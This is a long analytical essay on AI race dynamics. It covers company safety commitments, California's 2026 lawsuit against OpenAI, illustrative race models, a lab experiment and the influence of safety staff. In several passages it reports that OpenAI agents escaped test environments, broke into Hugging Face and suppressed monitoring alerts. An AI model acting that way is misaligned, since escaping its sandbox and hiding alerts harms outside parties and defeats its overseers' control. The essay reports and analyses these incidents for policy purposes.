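Critics of the Accord can point to the eight voluntary commitments that the White House persuaded AI companies to make in 2023, which included testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. For protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

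These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company may protect its models well without describing how, but outsiders then cannot rely on its promises because they have no way to check them.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies also promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and 20 eventually signed. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published plans. That record is better than the one on theft, perhaps because a published plan is easy to check and fairly cheap to write. OpenAI did not keep its pledge of a fifth of its compute, which would have cost much more.

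SB 53 makes some of these promises enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own published plan can face a fine. But the developer can change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which the law allowed as long as the company explained the change.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents.

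The state's two claims rest on laws that are older and broader than SB 53. One forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers a community. If the claims succeed, a company could face penalties for misleading the public about its safeguards even where no AI law required those safeguards. The Accord might then have more force than its text gives it.

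Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The two named defendants are OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count many more violations, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a separate one. Having to change its practices and give up profits could matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties.

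OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The case is at an early stage, and no court had ruled on the claims as of mid-November (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

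California sued OpenAI despite having financial reasons to go easy on it. Venture capitalists put $366 billion into the state's AI industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The lawsuit is some evidence that a state that depends on an industry's success can still hold a company in that industry to account.

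OpenAI also faces lawsuits over harm to users. In June, the Florida Attorney General filed a complaint that sought to hold Sam Altman personally liable. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight other states each sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. Personal liability of the kind Florida sought could make a founder more careful even if the company can easily afford the damages, although no founder's fortune would cover the damage from a catastrophe.

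### The case against more rules

Rules can protect the largest companies from competition. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of the revenue of a developer that has just passed the $500 million threshold, but only about 0.015% of the revenue of one that earns $32.6 billion. However, the threshold exempts start-ups, and the audit would cost any frontier developer far less than it spends on compute. This objection is stronger against compulsory insurance, because an insurer might charge a new developer much more than one with a long record, or refuse to cover it.

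Rules also take effect late. Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028, and several generations of models may come out before then. An earlier California proposal would have delayed audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to another analysis by a California State Assembly committee. Lawmakers who act sooner have to guess which precautions will matter, and may require ones that soon become useless. These problems are a better argument for rules that officials can update quickly than for waiting, since the auditing industry has little reason to grow until somebody requires audits.

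The threat of punishment can make companies secretive. Cooley warns developers that regulators and opponents in court could use audit findings against them. Bonta's lawsuit relies partly on problems that OpenAI disclosed, including agents that suppressed monitoring alerts. A rival might decide it is safer not to look for such problems, or not to write them down. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by setting much higher penalties for problems that companies conceal than for those they promptly report, but a $1 million maximum penalty leaves little room for that difference.

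Strict rules could also move the work to less careful developers. New York's law applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, so a developer cannot escape it just by moving its headquarters. But a foreign company that sells nothing there can ignore it, and so can anyone abroad who runs a model released for free. If the careful companies slow down and the others do not, the most dangerous models may come from places that no American court or auditor can reach.

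The risk a state takes by requiring a precaution on its own depends on the precaution. Better monitoring might add a few per cent to a developer's costs, which is unlikely to decide who leads the industry. A year's delay could let a foreign rival overtake the developer, so requiring one is much riskier than requiring an audit.

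## Would accurate beliefs slow the race?

Governments would have less need to require delays if companies slowed down voluntarily once they understood the danger. Companies might do so if overconfidence drives them, but competition could keep them racing anyway, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

In the model below, companies have a rival and a mistaken belief. The model is an illustration made for this text, not a published result, and its percentages are not estimates of any real risk.

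### A race between companies that misjudge the danger

Suppose n companies race to build a powerful AI system, and each chooses a speed, x, between 0 and 1. A company's chance of winning is its speed divided by the total speed of all the companies. If it wins, its system causes a disaster with probability θx, so greater speed makes the system more dangerous. The company believes this probability is θ̂x, and it is overconfident if θ̂ is smaller than θ.

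A company that wins safely gets a prize worth 1. A company that wins and causes a disaster gets no prize and pays a penalty of ℓ times the prize. Losers get nothing. If a company's rivals have a total speed of Y, it expects to earn

x / (x + Y) × [1 − θ̂(1 + ℓ)x].

More speed raises the first part, which is the chance of winning, and lowers the second, which is what the company thinks winning is worth. The best speed satisfies

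Y = θ̂(1 + ℓ)(x² + 2xY).

Companies with the same belief choose the same speed, so Y = (n − 1)x, and each company's speed is

x = (n − 1) / [(2n − 1) θ̂ (1 + ℓ)].

The true chance of disaster is θx, or

(θ/θ̂) × (n − 1)/(2n − 1) × 1/(1 + ℓ).

Both formulas hold only while x is at most 1. If a company believes the danger is so small that its formula gives a value above 1, it goes at top speed.

With two companies, a true θ of 0.9 and no penalty, the results are:

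| Beliefs about the danger | Speed of company A | Speed of company B | A's chance of winning | True chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 0.37 | 0.37 | 50% | 33% |
| A thinks it is half as large as it is | 0.63 | 0.42 | 60% | 49% |
| Both think it is half as large as it is | 0.74 | 0.74 | 50% | 67% |

Correcting both companies' beliefs halves the chance of disaster, but competition alone still keeps it at 33%. If both companies kept to a speed of 0.01, each would still win half the time and the chance of disaster would be 0.9%. Neither would keep to it without a rule, because if one did, the other would do best by going nearly ten times as fast, which would give it a 91% chance of winning.

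In the middle row, company B judges the danger correctly and still speeds up, from 0.37 to 0.42. Its overconfident rival, A, now has most of the total speed, so a little more speed raises B's chance of winning by a larger proportion than before. Overconfidence at one company therefore makes its competitor less careful too. A's chance of winning without a disaster falls from 33% to 26%, but B's falls to 25%, so A still ends up slightly ahead.

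Companies with accurate beliefs run the same 33% risk whether θ is 0.9 or 0.45, because they go twice as fast when the technology is half as dangerous. Two overconfident companies also believe that they are running a 33% risk, because they go faster in response to safety they only imagine. A chief executive who openly admits to a large risk may therefore still be badly overconfident.

A penalty can reduce risk as much as correcting companies' beliefs. If a company that caused a disaster lost as much as the prize is worth, two companies that both believed the danger was half its true size would slow to 0.37, and the true risk would return to 33%. With accurate beliefs and the same penalty, the risk would be 17%. If both companies lost that much no matter which one caused the disaster, the risk with accurate beliefs would be 20%.

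These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If danger rose with the square of speed, the risk would be 20% with accurate beliefs, rather than 33%, but it would still double if both companies believed the danger was half its true size. Under the original assumption about speed, and with accurate beliefs, the risk would rise from 33% with two companies to 40% with three and 44% with five. In the model, each company chooses its speed once, knows what its rivals will do and gains nothing from finishing early except a better chance of winning. A real company also wants revenue sooner, so it might take risks even without a rival, and overconfidence would then increase the danger in a monopoly too.

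### When fear makes a pause possible

A company in this model can always reduce the danger by slowing down a little. Some decisions are closer to choosing whether to build a system at all, and a change in beliefs can affect those decisions much more.

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post of August 2026, argues that this is true only if the players think the danger is small. Suppose that winning safely is worth W, a catastrophe costs D, and whoever builds the system has a probability p of causing one. If the other side pauses, a player that builds expects (1 − p)W − pD, while a player that also pauses gets nothing. Building is worthwhile only if

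p < W / (W + D).

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side wants to pause if it is sure that the other will. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together.

According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have both said it is not zero. If Amodei and Musk think extinction is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, they should already prefer a joint pause to building alone. But they may value winning more than that. One reader of the post objected that superintelligence might save a leader from dying of old age, which would make winning quickly worth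 far more to that person.

In a stag hunt, even a very frightened player races if it expects the other to race because, as in Tan's model, pausing alone would not prevent the catastrophe. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar argument about states and calls the situation a trust dilemma. Accurate beliefs can make an agreement stable, but each side still needs a way to check that the other is keeping it.

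*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would pause if racing carried a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they think losing control of the technology would be harmful enough. If they think it would be less harmful, closely matched states race, while a state with a clear lead may pause and the one behind it may then try to catch up. A smaller advantage for the winner and doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence both make a joint pause easier.

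This gives little reason for hope about AI companies, because the leading ones are closely matched and a growing number of their staff are sure that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful about governments. They cite open letters and opinion polls as signs of growing public fear of a loss of control, including a finding that 64% of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But polls of the public are weak evidence of the beliefs of the officials who would negotiate a pause. Two of the seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe.

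### An experiment in which people knew the risk

A laboratory game can show what people do when they are told the exact risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyses the choices of 338 people who were recruited online, put in pairs and each asked to act for a company in a technology race.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose safe development, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe development, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

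A winner who had made unsafe choices risked a setback that wiped out all their points from the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Winners who had always played unsafely faced the maximum, and those who had done so half the time faced half of it. Players had to pass a test on the rules, and their screens showed their current risk in every round.

| Maximum risk | Average points each if both always play safely | Average points each if both always play unsafely | Share of choices that were unsafe, from the second round |
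|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At 60% and 90%, two players who always played safely would have earned far more than two who never did. If players had to choose one course and stick to it, the game at these levels would be a stag hunt, because always playing safely is the best reply to a safe opponent but a poor reply to an unsafe one. Participants knew this, or could have worked it out, and still made unsafe choices more than half the time. They were strangers who could not talk to each other or sign an agreement.

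The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the difference was almost zero (0.03 standard deviations). People played less safely at 10% than at 60%, by about a third of a standard deviation. This comparison is weaker because the researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically clear.

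Participants' willingness to take risks did not predict unsafe play in the race either. Each had shown that willingness beforehand by choosing one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor of unsafe choices. In the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the two fullest analyses, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter if both players had just played safely (p = 0.048). In the other, the effect was smaller and could easily have been chance (p = 0.11). If a player's own last choice had been unsafe, being ahead seemed to make another unsafe choice more likely. The researchers looked for all these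 patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again.

In this experiment, the state of the race mattered more than participants' attitude to risk, though mainly through what the opponent had just done. This fits the competition account better than the overconfidence account. The experiment cannot decide between them, because every participant had a rival and none received a false estimate of the danger. A better test would give some participants a misleadingly low estimate, correct it halfway through for half of them, and let others develop the technology without a rival.

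The players were in a very different position from AI companies. They risked a couple of pounds, harmed nobody else and spent about 20 minutes on the whole experiment. Losing the race protected a player from any setback, but falling behind would not protect a company from a global catastrophe. AI companies also have boards, lawyers and safety staff who can object to a decision. Still, the game can show that people readily match a rival's risky move even when they know the odds and have no investors to please. It would be surprising if investors and a much larger prize removed that tendency.

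*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave the same game to AI language models and extended it to up to five players. The models had no common strategy. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated the value of a choice, and giving them the correct arithmetic could change what they did next. Pham and colleagues treat their results as exploratory and warn against using the models as substitutes for human players.

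### Mistakes about rivals

A company can judge the danger correctly and still misjudge its competitor. In the illustrative model, suppose both companies know θ but each believes its rival gets twice as much progress from the same speed. Both then go faster, and the risk rises from 33% to 40%. If each instead believes it gets twice as much progress as its rival, both slow down and the risk falls to 25%, because a company that feels sure of winning has more to lose from a disaster. Overrating its lead therefore makes a company more careful in this model, unlike overrating its safeguards, which is dangerous.

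It might seem to follow that companies should learn as much as possible about each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this can make a race more dangerous. Their model extends the one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to races that the better performer does not always win. There are two states, and each one's performance, k, is again its capability minus its safety. The first state wins with probability

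e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead counts. If one state's performance is 0.1 higher, it wins 52% of the time when m is 1 and 88% of the time when m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners then buys a larger increase in the chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare states that know both sides' capabilities, states that know only their own, and states that know neither. When capabilities are public, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less hard, but those who find they are close cut their precautions in order to win.

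The second effect is easiest to see in an extremely decisive race. There the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity also has a maximum of 1, at which losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. If enmity is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the gap is only 0.09, the leader chooses 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. News that a rival is close behind is therefore an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm when people learn it.

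In the main simulation, open information is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. States that don't even know their own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would help them, so they have less reason to do it. They are never more dangerous than states that know only their own capability.

AI companies probably know roughly how strong their own models are and what their rivals have released, but not what their rivals are testing. Whether knowing this would make them safer depends on how decisive the race is (m), which nobody has measured. A company that is too sure that more compute will bring victory will act as if m were high. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid, certain progress could add to the danger in this way. Their example was the excitement about language models, which looks much less like hype three years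 later.

In the model, risky tests also lead developers to take fewer precautions. If both the winner and the loser can cause a disaster through carelessness, each benefits less from its own precautions and so takes fewer. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests at several companies, not just the one with the best AI model, so this version probably describes AI better than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

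### Races against opponents who were not racing

The most harmful mistake a company can make about a rival is to believe in one that doesn't exist. In the illustrative model, a company that is alone but believes it faces an equal chooses a speed of 0.37 and runs a 33% risk of disaster to win a race it would have won at any speed.

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) argues that the United States did something similar twice. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with the physicist Leo Szilárd, urging President Roosevelt to support work on an atomic bomb before Germany built one. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941, and spending on it later reached 0.4% of American GDP. In June 1942 Germany decided against a comparable effort. Its officials and physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and its factories needed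 the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist on the German project, also could not rule out that a nuclear reaction would ignite the atmosphere.

Edward Teller had the same fear about the American project. His colleagues calculated that such a disaster was very unlikely, but some remained worried until the first test. Fear of Germany helped keep the work moving. Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

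The second case is the missile gap. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles, perhaps as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about 40.

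Belfield adds two examples. American intelligence in the mid-1950s expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had only 30 of its main new bomber in 1956 and made 93 in total. In the 1970s the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme, partly because it assumed that the United States had one too, even though President Nixon had announced the end of the American programme in 1969.

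In both main cases, the atomic bomb and the missile gap, people eventually learned the truth, but it did little to slow the race. The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in the autumn of 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and left the project. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. The United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000 of them. By then there were other motives to continue, including the war with Japan for the bomb and a real Soviet build-up for the missiles. Large projects also create jobs, careers and budgets that people want to protect. Correcting a false belief seems to do the most good before the money has been spent.

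One could object that this argument relies on hindsight, since nobody in 1939 could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons might have been worse than an unnecessary race. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to start, and that he chose his cases as warnings rather than to measure how often such mistakes happen. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949, four years after the war. They also underestimated Soviet progress on satellites before Sputnik's launch in 1957.

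AI companies probably face real competition, because their rivals sell new models every few months. But they cannot see what their rivals have built and not released. A company that wrongly believes a competitor is about to launch a far stronger system is in much the same position as the American air force in 1958, which overestimated the Soviet missile program. Independent inspectors could correct that mistake by reporting on unreleased models. However, if their report showed that the two companies were almost level, and the race were decisive enough, both would have a reason to cut corners on safety.

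## Can safety staff change what a company does?

A company's safety staff are usually the first to see it cutting corners, because they test models before customers use them and investigate when something goes wrong. But they work for the executives whose plans they may need to delay, so they have to persuade someone more senior to act on what they find.

### What gives a safety team influence

To find problems, a safety team needs people, compute and early access to models. A team that first sees a model a week before launch can do little more than approve it or ask for an expensive delay.

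To get problems fixed, a safety team needs some power over colleagues who would rather not wait. The strongest such power is the right to block a release, provided that executives can't bypass it. OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board by 2023, the year its directors dismissed Sam Altman. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an article in The Atlantic, reports that before dismissing him, the directors had discovered a breach of the safety board's protocols and concluded that he had not been open with them about it. OpenAI's 2026 rule that staff should pause work after a serious unexplained alert is much narrower, but it may be harder to evade because staff don't have to persuade an executive first.

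Reporting directly to the board helps safety staff when the chief executive blocks the changes they want. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the White House Accord calls for a board committee that would receive reports from the company's internal teams. This entitles safety staff to be heard by the board but doesn't give them the authority to stop a launch.

Staff can also threaten to resign or speak out. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and it worked. But a safety team with a few per cent of the workforce can't shut a company down by leaving, so its threat depends mostly on bad publicity. A researcher can also carry out the threat only once, and then loses access to the next model.

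### What keeps safety staff quiet

Safety staff usually own shares in the company. A researcher with $4 million of shares would lose $200,000 from a delay that cut the company's value by 5%. A thousand colleagues with the same holding would lose $200 million in total, and they would know which researcher had recommended the delay.

Safety teams also struggle to prove that they prevented anything. Suppose a team halves the yearly chance of a serious accident, from 4% to 2%. Over five years, the company has a 90% chance of avoiding an accident with the team and an 82% chance without it. Five years without an accident are therefore almost no evidence that the team achieved anything. A manager who launches a popular model, by contrast, has an obvious case for promotion.

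Some companies have used contracts to discourage criticism. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported this. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

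### Why pay for progress makes hidden risk attractive

How much a safety team has to catch also depends on the incentives of the managers who build AI models. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) models a company that pays a manager to complete a long project. The company can see progress, but not how hard the manager works or whether they cut corners. Cutting corners adds g to the speed of progress and λ to the rate of breakdowns, and the first breakdown ends the project.

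The manager's pay rises by β for each unit of progress and changes by ψ after a breakdown, so a penalty is a negative ψ. Cutting corners is worthwhile for the manager if

gβ + λψ ≥ 0.

The first term is the extra pay from going faster, and the second is the expected penalty from the extra breakdowns. To deter the manager, the penalty must therefore be at least

gβ / λ.

In one of the paper's examples, g is 2 and λ is 3. Suppose these are yearly rates and the manager earns $300,000 for each unit of progress. Cutting corners then brings in an extra $600,000 a year and adds breakdowns at a rate of three a year, so a penalty of $200,000 for a breakdown cancels the gain. The penalty has to grow with the reward, and it has to be much larger if breakdowns are rare:

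| Reward for each unit of progress | Extra breakdowns a year from cutting corners | Smallest penalty that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 3 | $200,000 |
| $600,000 | 3 | $400,000 |
| $300,000 | 0.3 | $2 million |
| $300,000 | 0.03 | $20 million |

A rate of three breakdowns a year might describe failed experiments. Serious accidents are closer to the last row, where cutting corners causes one extra breakdown every 33 years. Few managers could pay a $20 million penalty, and a company can withhold only money it has not yet paid them. These penalties are calculated for a manager who is indifferent to risk, so a smaller one would deter a manager who dislikes it.

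Penalties also cost the company money, because a manager who dislikes risk wants higher pay for accepting them. Bonatti and colleagues find that, under certain assumptions, the company does best to let the manager take risks without penalty while the project is far from completion, when a breakdown would destroy little value. Near completion, the company penalises breakdowns and rewards progress less, and the manager's effort drops abruptly when this change happens.

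That result is worrying for AI because the model includes only the company's own losses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company, during a test, which is a stage when a company following this contract might tolerate risk. The model would leave out any losses to Hugging Face.

In the economic model, the company needs penalties only because it cannot see which managers are cutting corners. A safety team that can read the training records and test the AI model can show the company who is doing so, and the company can then forbid it. Giving a safety team this access could therefore replace a penalty too large for any employee to pay, but it would not help if the executives themselves wanted to cut corners.

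### Silence at NASA

Staff may keep quiet about safety even when they own no shares, as happened at NASA, the American space agency. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its seven astronauts. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) draws on the official inquiry to explain why people had not pressed their concerns. NASA's leaders feared that delays would help politicians who wanted to end the shuttle programme. Employees understood this, and saw that they would be better off keeping quiet about safety problems that might cause a delay.

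Astronauts kept quiet too, although their own lives were at risk. Mike Mullane, who flew on the shuttle, wrote that he and his colleagues were terrified of losing their place in line for a flight. They worried less about their mortgages than about "losing a dream". Many AI researchers probably feel similarly about working on the most advanced models.

More than a year after the accident, NASA's staff still did not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with managers, according to a survey reported in CBS News' *NASA Workers Afraid To Speak Up*. SpaceDaily reported that the astronaut Jim Wetherbee said people feared they would become ineffective if they spoke up too much, but did not fear being fired. A safety researcher at an AI company might have the same fear, because managers can stop inviting someone to meetings without dismissing them.

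In January 2024, Janet Karika, a senior NASA adviser, said that "organizational silence" was still common at the agency, according to *NASA vows to battle 'organizational silence' as problems arise amid Artemis delays* (2024), in the Orlando Sentinel. But NASA had just postponed its next crewed Moon mission by at least ten months, partly because of a review of problems on the previous flight. It seems an organisation can learn to accept delay, though NASA had lost two shuttles and 14 astronauts by then.

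AI researchers should find it easier to speak up than astronauts did, because a researcher who falls out with one developer can usually find work at another, while astronauts had no other employer to move to.

### What happened when staff objected

OpenAI's superalignment team worked on controlling AI smarter than people. In 2023, the company pledged the team a fifth of the compute it had secured. Two prominent researchers led the team, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

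The team's research included *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published by Collin Burns and colleagues in December 2023. It tested whether a weak model's imperfect answers could train a much stronger model, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The stronger model usually outperformed the weak one, but did less well than it would have if trained on correct answers. Although the team produced research, it had no way to make executives hand over the compute they had promised.

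Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including Burns and co-founder John Schulman. A safety team gains little independence from a budget if it has to ask executives for each part of the money.

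Zoë Hitzig, one of two more researchers who resigned publicly in February 2026, left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit the medical fears and relationship troubles that people had shared with the chatbot, according to Scripps News. OpenAI says it will label advertisements and not let them influence answers, but Hitzig doubts that these promises will last, Tech Brew (2026) reported.

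Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left the same week. He wrote in a letter that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he did not say exactly why he was leaving. So his letter is weak evidence about any particular decision at Anthropic, though he was senior enough to have seen many of them.

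Some OpenAI staff seem to have warned the company before its agents escaped from their test environments. The New York Times reported on 29 September that employees had told executives about weaknesses in security and model monitoring, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*. If so, raising the danger internally was not enough to prevent the escapes. It is unclear how specific the warnings were.

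Two days later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, partly in disappearing messages, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The three deny breaking any rules. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Balesni said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests, while the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

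Outsiders can't settle this dispute, and any company has good reason to protect its designs. But whoever is right, the dismissals could make other staff more cautious. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and he says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. Colleagues who do similar work may now tell outside evaluators less.

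David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in October. His essay in The Atlantic supports the overconfidence account. It describes a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* reported OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

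Public cases in which staff objections clearly stopped or delayed a release are hard to find. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns, and someone at the company presumably found the problems, but news reports do not attribute the decision to a staff objection. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in early September in protest at the race to build self-improving AI, and Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown later that month, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Amodei had other reasons for the call, including the break-ins, so the timing alone does not show that Coxon influenced him.

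Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. Her objections may have led to the firing, but the company said the two were unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

Public cases probably make safety staff look less influential than they are, because a researcher who persuades a manager to delay a launch by two weeks has no reason to resign or write about it publicly. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign did change how OpenAI treats departing staff, but only after press coverage, and the dispute was about a contract rather than a model.

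### A separate team or everyone's job

Companies often say that safety is part of every team's work, as Anthropic did when it disputed an outside count of its safety staff. This argument has considerable merit, because the engineers who build a model can correct a flaw months before a separate team would see it, and they may ignore advice from specialists who do not understand their work. Robinson also thinks that culture matters more than any specific rule.

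The weakness is that the same people are then both rewarded for progress and asked to judge whether it is safe. In the model by Bonatti and colleagues, it takes a large penalty to keep such people honest. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on progress has a β of zero, so they gain nothing by overlooking a risk. The paper does not model a separate team, but its condition suggests paying reviewers in cash, or at least not in bonuses for launches.

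Before the Columbia accident, NASA had plenty of engineers who cared about safety, but the shuttle programme's managers controlled both the deadlines and the exceptions to technical requirements. The official inquiry into the accident recommended giving decisions about exceptions to a separate technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs.

A safety team with a veto could block too much. It would take the blame for an accident but get no credit for a useful product, so it might demand another test whenever it had any doubt. Executives would then look for ways around it. One remedy is to let the team stop a launch for a fixed period, after which the chief executive could overrule it only by giving written reasons to the board.

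A company can both make every engineer responsible for safety and have a separate team check the results. The White House Accord leans toward this approach, and Business Standard reported that the accord's internal checking team should also make sure the company fixes any problems. The case for adding a veto is strong for dangers that could harm many people outside the company, because a mistaken launch might be irreversible, whereas a mistaken delay costs money.

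### What whistleblower laws protect

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but the 13 signatories of the 2024 letter were worried about dangerous conduct that was still legal.

California's SB 53 partly closed this gap in January 2026. It protects employees who report that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

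But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovered a danger by chance would not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, so it probably does not protect someone who shares confidential details with an outside researcher or a journalist.

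Other states have taken smaller steps. Connecticut's law requires internal channels for reporting risks and protects whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States*. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* reported that New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies. The portal makes dangers easier to report but does not by itself stop employers from retaliating.

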